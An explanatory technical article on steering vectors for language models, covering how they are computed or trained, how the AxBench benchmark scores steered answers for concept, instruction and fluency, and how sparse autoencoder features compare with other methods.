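# Steering vectors for language models: training them to induce a named concept and scoring the result

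## What a steering vector is and what it means to induce a named concept

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's activations to bring a chosen concept into the model's answers. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The vector sets the direction of the change, and the developer multiplies it by a number that sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same, so the developer can switch the effect off at any time. With a working vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, a model will mention the bridge in its reply to almost any question.

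The usual ways to control what a model writes are prompting and fine-tuning. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) argues that prompting is versatile but brittle and labour-intensive, while fine-tuning is powerful but expensive. A steering vector for Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights, consists of only 4,096 numbers for the direction and one for the strength. Much of the evidence on how steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a benchmark covering hundreds of concepts. In its first results, plain prompting beat every steering method on average.

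### Activations, layers and the two stages of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The request "How can I make a cake?" is about seven tokens, plus a few formatting tokens that mark whose turn it is. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is called the model's width. The width is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama-2-7B.

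The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-2-7B and 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the list's current values. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and a token's activation at a given layer is the state of the stream at that point. After the last layer, the model converts the most recent token's activation into a probability for every possible next token and picks one.

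A language model produces an answer in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, running each new token through all the layers before generating the next. To avoid repeating work, the model stores what attention needs from every token it has processed in the KV cache. A change made during prefill can therefore still affect the model during decode. If a developer alters a prompt token's activation after layer 10, the later layers store altered entries for that token, and the model uses these entries to generate every token of the answer.

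The developer can choose where to add the vector. Full-sequence steering adds it at every prompt token and every generated token, or about 148 times for a 20-token request and a 128-token answer. Prompt-only steering adds it at a few prompt tokens (four in the version Bao and colleagues favour) and no generated tokens. Both methods add it at a single layer, usually near the middle of the model.

### Adding a direction, or clamping it

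Write h for the activation of one token at the chosen layer, v for the steering direction and α for the steering factor, an ordinary number. The steering vector is the operation that replaces h by h + αv. (Many papers use "steering vector" for v alone.)

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers each, the steering vector is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, and α = 5. Adding αv = (3, 0, 4) to an activation of (1, −2, 0.5) gives (4, −2, 4.5). An activation's component along v is the sum of its entries multiplied by the matching entries of v. Here that component is 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1 before steering and 2.4 + 0 + 3.6 = 6 afterwards. Adding αv raises the component by 5 whatever its starting value.

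Clamping, the main alternative, sets the component to a fixed value. It removes whatever the activation already has along v and then adds αv, which gives h + αv − (u·h)u, where u is v rescaled to length 1. With the same numbers the component ends at 5 for every token. The difference shows on a second token that had a component of 5 to begin with:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1, −2, 0.5) | (3, 1, 4) |
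| Component along v | 1 | 5 |
| After addition | (4, −2, 4.5) | (6, 1, 8) |
| Component along v | 6 | 10 |
| After clamping | (3.4, −2, 3.7) | (3, 1, 4) |
| Component along v | 5 | 5 |

Addition doubles the second token's component, while clamping leaves that token alone.

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* and found that addition is the most popular steering operation, although some of the comparisons they collected favour other operations. Wu and colleagues tested addition against clamping with directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of candidate directions. On an overall score from 0 to 2, addition averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088, both poor results. The gap depended on the model. Clamping's score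 roughly doubled from the 2-billion-parameter to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, while addition's hardly changed. Bao and colleagues found no essential difference between the two operations for directions they trained by gradient descent, and they recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less compute.

### Why only the product matters after training

After training, the factor α and the length of the direction v are interchangeable. Halving α to 2.5 and doubling v to (1.2, 0, 1.6) leaves the product αv at (3, 0, 4), so both pairs steer identically. The same is true of clamping, because u does not depend on the length of v.

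A steering factor alone is a poor guide to the strength of the push. For example, Wu and colleagues rescale most of their directions to length 1, then multiply each one by the steering factor and by the largest value the concept reaches on a set of evaluation texts. A factor of 1.0 in their results can therefore produce pushes of quite different sizes for two concepts.

How αv is split between α and v can still matter during training. Adam, the optimiser that most of this work uses, takes steps whose size depends mainly on the learning rate. Suppose one step moves each entry of v by 0.04. If α = 5, that step moves each entry of αv by 0.2. If α = 2.5 and v is twice as long, αv starts at the same value, but the same step moves each entry by only 0.1. If the optimiser also learns α, a longer v makes each change in α move αv further. Bao and colleagues use the split to derive how the two learning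 rates should scale with the width of the model. Treating αv as a single quantity would have given them little guidance.

### What counts as a named concept

A named concept is a property of an answer's text, given as a short description. Three examples from AxBench are "terms related to online gambling and casinos", "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects". About two thirds of the benchmark's concepts concern ordinary text. Most of the rest concern code, including details such as the markers that end a comment, and a smaller share concern mathematics.

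Inducing a concept means getting the model to include it in an answer that still does what the user asked. One example in the AxBench training data pairs the concept of biochemistry with a question about which colours people associate with Christmas. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answer, which names the colours and is full of biochemistry, comparing the reds to anthocyanins and the greens to chlorophylls.

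Concepts of this kind differ from character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a manner of responding and can't be recognised by subject matter. These concepts also differ from tasks such as classification, where the model should turn a given input into a given kind of output. In their survey, Wehner and colleagues distinguished content, behavioural characteristics and tasks, and found that most papers steer behaviour.

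Traits seem easier to induce than content concepts, at least with simple vectors. Bao and colleagues base this observation on one recipe, which subtracts the average activation over texts without a property from the average over texts with it. Earlier researchers had used the recipe successfully on traits, but on AxBench it scored only about 0.3 out of 2, in settings where prompting scored 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.1 on the larger one. The comparison is loose because the trait studies used different models and measures of success. In their survey, Wehner and colleagues list eight papers that succeeded in steering content and none that failed, against 56 successes and eight failures for behaviour, but these counts don't settle the matter because they depend on what researchers chose to attempt and publish. Wehner and colleagues also cite the AxBench results as evidence that directions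 optimised for the desired output control concrete topics better than directions read off from activations. This fits a narrower claim, that content concepts are hard for the simple recipe but less so for trained vectors. Bao and colleagues expect their own method to work on traits too, but did not test this.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose a user asks a model "How can I make a cake?" while a vector for online gambling and casinos is active. A good steered answer would be a usable recipe that, for example, compares choosing the oven temperature to placing a bet and calls a well-risen sponge a jackpot. Steering fails if the model gives an ordinary recipe with no trace of gambling, or if it ignores the request and writes only about slot machines and welcome bonuses.

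Wu and colleagues give examples of a steered model missing the concept and of it ignoring the request, both produced by the same direction at different strengths. They asked the model to explain natural selection while steering it toward positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences. At a factor of 0.2, the model compared natural selection to children with different skills on a playground, then gave a standard explanation with no particular cheer. At 1.0, it gave a passable answer that described a vibrant meadow full of diverse creatures and loosely tied the scene to evolution. At 1.2, its answer was useless because it wrote fluent sentences about picnics, laughter and companionship but never got to natural selection.

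A strongly steered model can also produce incoherent fragments that happen to contain the right words. AxBench therefore has another language model grade each answer separately on how well it expresses the concept, how well it responds to the instruction, and how fluent it is.

### Where the method came from

In the 2010s, researchers noticed that directions in the space of word vectors, the numerical representations of single words, seemed to encode concepts. In 2016 Larsen and colleagues similarly steered an image generator with directions for visual attributes. For language models, Wu and colleagues trace the term "steering vector" to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022). *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* sought an alternative to costly fine-tuning and unreliable prompt search. Subramani and colleagues froze the model and, for each sentence, used gradient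 descent to find the vector z that maximised the summed log probability of the sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it and z. They tried adding z at the input embeddings, after the attention step, after the feed-forward step, and just before the output. Each vector was fitted to a single sentence, whereas a vector for a named concept should make that concept appear in the answer to any question.

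In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner and colleagues (2023) computed directions from the model's activations on contrasting inputs, without optimisation. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky and colleagues (2024) used whole sets of examples, averaging the difference in activations between texts that show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and texts that do not. The same year, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract many directions from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they clamped it to a high value, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

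Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and that how far an activation extends along that direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. If so, adding αv strengthens the concept and changes little else. Wehner and colleagues note that the hypothesis has critics, and list other proposals in which concepts form fuzzy clusters, circles or curved surfaces. The shape matters for steering because adding a vector shifts every activation in the same direction. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, no single vector could move every day to the next one. A trained vector depends less on the hypothesis than a computed one does, because gradient descent only has to find a vector that makes the desired answers more likely when added, even if it doesn't match how the model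 represents the concept.

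## Scoring a steered answer for concept, instruction and fluency

To score a steering method on one concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions at random from AlpacaEval, a public set of requests for testing chat models. They draw without regard to the concept, so a question about which herbs to dry may be paired with the concept of online gambling. The model answers each instruction with the vector active, in at most 128 tokens (about a hundred words). It samples tokens at temperature 1.0, without the penalties on repeated tokens that steering researchers often apply. Wu and colleagues left the penalties out because they don't reflect normal use of a language model.

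Five of the ten instructions are used to choose the steering factor, and only the answers to the other five count towards the score. A score averaged over 500 concepts is therefore based on 2,500 answers.

The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the benchmark's training answers. It reads each answer under three separate prompts and gives a grade of 0, 1 or 2 under each:

| Grade | Text the judge reads | 0 | 1 | 2 |
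|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Answer and concept description | Absent | Present, but minimal or awkward | Fully and naturally worked in |
| Instruct | Answer and instruction | Unrelated | Minimally or indirectly related | Clearly and directly related |
| Fluency | Answer only | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Almost perfect |

The judge has to write a short explanation before each grade, which worked much better in Wu and colleagues' trials than asking for the grade alone. When they tried a single prompt covering both the instruction and the concept, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency grade to catch incoherent fragments that would pass on the other two grades.

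The instruct grade is narrower than its name suggests. The prompt tells the judge to consider only whether the answer is on topic, regardless of grammar, coherence or how informative it is. A wrong answer can therefore earn a 2. Bao and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to bring concepts into its solutions to arithmetic word problems, and the instruct grade averaged 1.881 out of 2. The share of correct solutions was 61%, down from 79% without any concept. (Part of that drop may come from solutions written as computer code, which they marked wrong if the final number was missing.)

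Wu and colleagues print the judge's grades for their natural selection answers, which they steered toward positive sentiments. The meadow answer received 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency. An answer steered with a sparse autoencoder direction received the same three grades, although it described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees. The playground answer received 0, 2 and 1. The paper prints the same grades for the picnic answer, almost certainly by mistake, since that answer expressed the concept and ignored the question.

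### Combining the three grades

If an answer's grades are c, i and f, its overall score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any grade is 0. Of the 27 possible combinations of grades, 19 contain a zero. The other eight give only four different scores:

| Grades, in any order | Overall score | Plain average | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.33 | 19 |
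| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because one poor grade lowers it sharply. If a user asks for a cake recipe and the steered model writes fluently about slot machines instead, the answer gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency. The plain average is 1.33, while the harmonic mean is 0. An ordinary recipe with no trace of gambling would get 0, 2 and 2, which also gives a plain average of 1.33. Under a plain average, a vector with no effect would therefore tie with the meadow answer, which at least attempted both tasks.

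The choice of how to combine the three scores can reverse a ranking. On the arithmetic problems, Bao and colleagues compared a full-sequence vector with a prompt-only vector on Gemma-2-2B. The full-sequence vector averaged 1.184 for concept, 1.089 for instruction and 0.875 for fluency. The prompt-only vector averaged 0.330, 1.936 and 1.078, so it mostly left the concept out. The prompt-only vector is slightly ahead on a plain average of the three scores, at 1.11 to 1.05, but well behind on the overall score, at 0.362 to 0.657.

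Because there are only three possible grades, most of this effect comes from the zeros. Raising the concept grade of an otherwise perfect answer from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to its score, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. A geometric mean would also be 0 whenever any grade is 0, and it differs from the harmonic mean by less than 0.1 on every other combination. The overall score therefore depends mostly on how many answers avoid a 0 on every grade, and less on how good those answers are.

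### Averaging over answers

The overall score of a method is the average of its per-answer scores. Averaging each grade across answers first and then taking the harmonic mean usually gives a higher number. Suppose one answer gets 2, 2 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Their scores are 2 and 0, which average 1. Their average grades are 1, 2 and 2, and the harmonic mean of those is 1.5. This is higher because the first answer's concept grade partly makes up for the second answer's zero.

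The harmonic mean of the average grades can be much higher than the overall score. When Bao and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B on the arithmetic problems, the average grades were 1.124 for concept, 1.881 for instruction and 1.167 for fluency. Their harmonic mean is about 1.32, but the reported overall score is 1.029. For the much larger Qwen2.5-32B, the two numbers are 1.54 and 1.472. The narrower gap suggests that the larger model failed outright on fewer answers. Because the two numbers differ, readers cannot calculate an overall score from published average grades.

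The average overall score gives a range for how many answers failed. Every answer without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so the share of such answers is at least half the average and no more than the average itself. Prompting Gemma-2-2B scored 0.698 on one of AxBench's concept lists, so between 35% and 70% of the answers avoided a zero, and at least 30% failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. The simple difference of averages scored 0.297 on the same list, so at least 70% of its answers failed.

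### Prompting and fine-tuning as yardsticks

AxBench compares steering vectors with prompts that ask for the concept. Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini write a prompt telling another model to include the concept in its responses, even where it seems out of context. GPT-4o-mini may add examples to the prompt, which is then placed before each test instruction. For the concept of positive sentiments, the prompt suggested that a question about the weather could lead to the joy of a sunny day. With this prompt, Gemma-2-9B compared natural selection to a sculptor refining a work of art, then explained it with an example about birds' beaks. The judge gave the answer 1 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5.

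The other comparison is with fine-tuning on the 72 training answers that contain the concept. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA keeps the original weights and adds small trained matrices to them, and LoReFT trains a small transformation of the activations at several layers. The Gemma-2 scores below come from AxBench, and the Gemma-3 scores come from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the RePS training method. The fine-tuning rows all use the standard loss, which raises the probability of the training answers.

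| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698, 0.731 | 1.075, 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| LoReFT | 0.701, 0.722 | 0.777, 0.764 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoRA | 0.637, 0.641 | 0.602, 0.580 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637, 0.714 | – | – | – |

Each Gemma-2 model has two scores because AxBench has a separate list of 500 concepts for each of two layers. Prompting doesn't involve a layer, so its two scores differ only because of the concepts and chance.

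Prompting works much better on larger models. It does about as well as fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and clearly better on Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma-3 scores aren't directly comparable with the Gemma-2 scores, because the Gemma-3 tests used only 100 concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues chose 768 tokens because prompting scored highest on average at that length. Bao and colleagues kept the 128-token limit when they prompted Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 1.060, about the same as Gemma-2-9B. Some of Gemma-3's apparent advantage may therefore come from the longer answers.

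The fine-tuning scores are weak evidence of what fine-tuning could achieve. Wu and colleagues describe LoReFT's results on the larger models as close to catastrophic failure and say that a more thorough search of training settings might help. Bao and colleagues suspect that LoReFT has more capacity than the task needs. They found that even a smaller version could overfit the 72 examples on Gemma-2-2B, so that it steered well on the training instructions but not on new ones.

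AxBench's training data may also disadvantage every trained method. For a mathematical concept, the training instructions are mathematics problems, whereas the test instructions are general requests from AlpacaEval. Prompting avoids this mismatch because it needs no training data. For the Gemma-3 tests, Wu and colleagues replaced the training instructions with general ones.

### When a gap between two methods counts

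Scores vary widely from concept to concept. In Bao and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation across concepts was between 0.32 and 0.40 for trained vectors and about 0.23 for prompting, so prompting gives more even results. The standard error of an average score, a measure of its uncertainty, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of concepts. With a standard deviation of 0.37, the standard error is about 0.017 for 500 concepts and 0.037 for 100.

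A comparison involves two uncertain averages. If they were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √2 times that of a single average, or 0.023 for 500 concepts and 0.052 for 100. By the usual rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap once it reaches about twice its standard error, which is roughly 0.05 for 500 concepts and 0.10 for 100.

This calculation is usually too cautious, because researchers test both methods on the same concepts. Some concepts are hard for every method. One of Bao and colleagues' vectors scored 0 on end-of-comment markers in code, for instance, and a second method that also scored 0 there would add nothing to the difference. If r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across concepts, the standard error of the difference is 0.37 × √(2(1 − r)/n):

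| Concepts | One score | Difference, r = 0 | Difference, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.083 |

The last row gives the scores for full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues had the resources to test on only 20 concepts in AxBench. Its scores of 0.637 and 0.714 don't show whether it does better or worse than LoRA or LoReFT.

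In Bao and colleagues' best result on Qwen2.5-32B, their vector scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.060, averaged over 100 concepts. The gap is 0.042, and the standard deviations they report for each method give it a standard error of about 0.041 if the two methods' scores are independent. The vector matched prompting, but this result doesn't establish that it did better. A strong positive correlation between the two methods' scores would make the gap more convincing, but the published averages don't show whether there is one.

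Pairing removes only the variation that both methods share. For one type of vector on Gemma-2-9B, Bao and colleagues tried ten random splits of the instructions into one set for choosing the factor and another for scoring. The score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with a standard deviation of 0.021. A comparison between that vector and a method with no factor to choose would include this noise even if both were scored on the same concepts. Bao and colleagues and the RePS paper both report their main results from a single random seed.

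AxBench uses a win rate to compare methods concept by concept. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scores higher than a sparse autoencoder direction, with a tie counted as half a win. Prompting had a win rate of 94.5%, LoReFT 89.0% and the simple difference of averages 58.7%. The win rate is less sensitive to a few concepts with extreme scores, but it ignores the size of each win.

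### Other measures of steered answers

Many steering researchers count successes instead of grading answers. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 50 prompts per concept and counted the answers that showed the desired behaviour, with and without steering. Their success rate is the increase in that count with steering, divided by 50. For sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B, a steering vector computed as a simple difference of averages had a success rate of 18%, or nine more answers. For sentiment in Twitter posts, the rate was −2%, or one fewer answer.

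Subtracting the unsteered count is an advantage over AxBench, which gives a steered answer full credit for a concept that would have appeared anyway. One of AxBench's concepts is "statements about the nature and condition of entities", which probably describes most ordinary answers. The success rate doesn't measure how strongly or naturally an answer expresses the behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues add a relevance score from 0 to 10. But they average it only over answers that show the desired behaviour, which means a method that ruins most of its other answers could still have a high relevance score.

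For some concepts, a short program can replace the judge. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues wrote such checks for 20 rules, including "respond with emojis" and "use only capital letters", and used them to test whether vectors could suppress these behaviours. The emoji check gives 2 for three or more emojis, 1 for one or two, and 0 for none. The capitals check gives twice the fraction of words that are in capitals. A program gives the same text the same grade every time and takes very little compute.

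A simple check can still measure the wrong thing. The check for "use only passive voice sentences" gives full marks for a single passive verb. The check for a numbered list looks for digits followed by a full stop, so a sentence ending in "1937." would pass. Simple checks are also hard to write for a concept like biochemistry, which an answer can express through thousands of different words. Even for the 20 rules, Wu and colleagues used a language model to grade instruct and fluency.

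Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so if every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Incoherent text usually has high perplexity, so perplexity is an easy automatic check for damage from strong steering. But it is a poor substitute for the fluency grade. Text that repeats the same phrase can have very low perplexity, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. A good steered answer can also have high perplexity, because the concept may be unlikely in that context, as with casino comparisons in a cake recipe. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the answer contains the right concept or addresses the question.

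## Directions read from a model's activations

The least compute-intensive way to get a steering direction is to run example texts through the model, record its activations and compute a direction from them. This process doesn't generate any steered answers, so it doesn't test whether adding the direction will change what the model writes. In AxBench, some of the directions that best detect a concept barely induce it.

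### The example answers in AxBench

AxBench provides 144 example answers per concept, 72 that contain the concept and 72 that don't. To produce the answers that contain the concept, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini classify the concept as text, code or mathematics. They then draw instructions of that type from public datasets and have GPT-4o-mini respond to each one and include the concept in its answer.

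The negative examples represent the model's normal behaviour. Their instructions cover all three types (70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics). The model that the vector will steer writes the answers, with no mention of any concept. All concepts share the same negatives, which helps keep the cost below one cent per concept.

The positive and negative sets differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the negatives. For a code concept, all the positives answer programming requests, while most of the negatives answer ordinary questions. A direction computed from these sets may partly reflect the difference between the two models' writing styles, or between code and prose.

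### Difference in means

The simplest recipe subtracts the average activation over the negative examples from the average over the positive ones:

v = (1/N₊) Σ h₊ − (1/N₋) Σ h₋

Here h₊ runs over the activations of all N₊ tokens in the positive examples, and h₋ over those of the N₋ tokens in the negative examples. Averaging cancels features that vary the same way in both sets, such as sentence length, and leaves those that consistently differ between them.

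Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers. The concept raises the first number by 2. Formality is unrelated to the concept, but formal texts raise both numbers by 3 and informal texts lower both by 3.

| | With the concept | Without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Formal text | (5, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Informal text | (−1, −3) | (−3, −3) |
| Average | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The difference in means is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. Adding twice the rescaled direction to the activation of the informal text without the concept gives (−1, −3), which is the activation of the informal text with the concept.

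This works because both columns contain the same mix of formal and informal text. If all the positives were formal and all the negatives informal, the difference would be (5, 3) − (−3, −3) = (8, 6), which is mostly formality. The mismatch between GPT-4o-mini's answers and Gemma's could distort AxBench directions in the same way.

Many researchers use only the last token of each text, because its activation can draw on everything before it. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) describes this version and points out that the two averages also define a classifier, which assigns a text to whichever average is nearer. In the example, the direction is ideal for steering, but the classifier gets two of the four texts wrong. The formal text without the concept, (3, 3), is nearer to (2, 0) than to (0, 0), and the informal text with the concept is nearer to (0, 0).

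### Principal components, tomography and probes

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Wu and colleagues apply it to the positive examples after subtracting their average. The method does not distinguish variation related to the concept from other variation. In the example, the two texts with the concept differ only in formality, so the result is (0.71, 0.71), the formality direction.

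Linear artificial tomography tries to fix this by pairing activations at random, subtracting one from the other, rescaling each difference to length 1 and taking the first principal component of the differences. If a pair contains the two formal texts, their difference is the concept direction, (1, 0). But the pairing ignores the labels, so many pairs contain two positives or two negatives, and their differences can't reflect the presence of the concept. Wu and colleagues found no significant change in either method's results when they switched between the positive examples and the full set, which suggests that neither method makes much use of the contrast between positive and negative examples.

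A linear probe is a classifier trained on the labels. It takes the dot product of a token's activation h with v and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−h·v)), that the text contains the concept. Gradient descent adjusts v until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, so the training target is the label rather than the model's answer.

In the example, the probe would settle on (0.71, −0.71). Subtracting the second number from the first cancels formality, leaving 2 for both texts with the concept and 0 for both texts without it, so the probe detects the concept perfectly. But steering along this direction also changes the second number, which the concept never affects. Raising the first number by 2 lowers the second by 2, so the informal text without the concept moves from (−3, −3) to (−1, −5). No text in the example has a second number of −5.

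### Detecting a concept and causing it

AxBench tests detection separately from steering. The test texts include hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might be about a bank that lends money.

The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the two-number example, the difference in means ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and the probe ranks all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

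Wu and colleagues obtained these averages over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with steering measured by the overall score:

| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
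| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference in means does, but has the lowest steering score in the table. The two sparse autoencoder rows give a cleaner comparison because both use directions from the same dictionary. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. For the difference in means on Gemma-2-9B, moving from layer 20 to layer 31 lowered detection only slightly, from 0.955 to 0.921, but halved the steering score from 0.322 to 0.158.

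A simple classifier can also reach a high AUROC on this data without using activations. One that only counts the words in each text scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that it relies on statistical regularities in text written by language models.

A direction can separate two classes without changing the output. As in the example, a probe may put weight on numbers that merely help it cancel noise. Later layers may also not use the direction. Detection only requires the information to be present in the activation, but steering requires later layers to respond to it by making the concept's words more likely. Later layers may also respond in an unwanted way. If a direction records that the previous word was "primary", pushing along it could make the model write "school", as though the previous word were "primary".

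Detection can still help with steering. Attention heads are the parallel units of an attention step, and Torop and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering only the heads where a concept was easiest to detect worked better than steering all of them. They also cite several studies in which the difference in means steered better than principal components or probe weights, as it did in AxBench.

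### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labelled examples. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets many of the values to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most features at zero for any given token. Each feature has an encoder direction, which is used to measure it, and a decoder direction, which the feature contributes to the activation. Researchers usually steer with the decoder direction.

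SAE features come without names, and the labels for those in AxBench come from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have described features based on the texts that activate them. Wu and colleagues drew their concepts from these descriptions, so every AxBench concept has a matching feature. Adding that feature's decoder direction still steered worse on average than adding the difference in means.

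Wu and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to the labels. They say Neuronpedia's descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings, and that better labels might raise the scores. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were also at a disadvantage because the only ones available came from the base model, while the benchmark steers the version trained to follow instructions.

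### Choosing features by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench tested many features unsuited to steering. It distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

A feature's output score measures how strongly amplifying the feature promotes the words it should promote. To find those words, the method passes the feature's decoder direction through the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores, and keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The model then runs once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified. If the best-ranked of the 20 tokens in that run has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, the output score is (1 − r/V)p minus the same quantity without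 amplification, which is close to zero. A score near 1 means that the amplified model is almost certain to write the best-ranked token next.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2 responded to the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A feature at layer 22 had an output score of 0.808 and promoted the word "hair". When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" by describing a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Features in the first half of the layers were mostly input features, output features appeared mainly in the last third, and few features were both.

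On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, removing features with low output scores raised the average:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported for SAEs at these layers. Much of that improvement did not come from filtering, because their unfiltered features already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Filtering multiplied those scores by about 1.9 and 1.2, respectively.

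The rest probably comes from differences in setup. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, a lower temperature and different instructions. They also averaged each grade over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, which usually gives a higher score than AxBench's order of operations. These differences make it risky to compare 0.546 with AxBench's 0.602 for LoRA, or its 0.630 for ReFT-r1, a direction trained by gradient descent.

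The filter also changes which concepts are included in the score. AxBench averages over all 500 concepts at each layer, whereas the 0.546 score covers only those whose features passed the filter. In a broader sample of Gemma-2 features, a cut-off of just 0.01 removed about 60%. Developers are left without a vector for any concept the filter discards.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, offer a better check, because they followed AxBench's procedure more closely. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested 100 features from each. Before any selection, their scores were close to AxBench's:

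| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The last row uses their own measure. They amplified one feature at a time, recorded how much the average log probability of the model's most likely next tokens changed, and favoured the features with the largest change in either direction. They then kept whichever group of features steered best for each SAE, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Even with that advantage, selection roughly doubled the score on Gemma-2-9B but left it far below 0.546. Choosing features by their effect on the output clearly helps, but the highest figure in this dispute seems to be due in large part to how Arad and colleagues scored it.

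Wang and colleagues also measured how well a language model could use feature descriptions to predict which texts activate the features. SAEs that scored higher on this test tended to steer better, but the rank correlation was only 0.298. For two SAEs picked at random, the one with the more accurate descriptions also steers better about 65% of the time.

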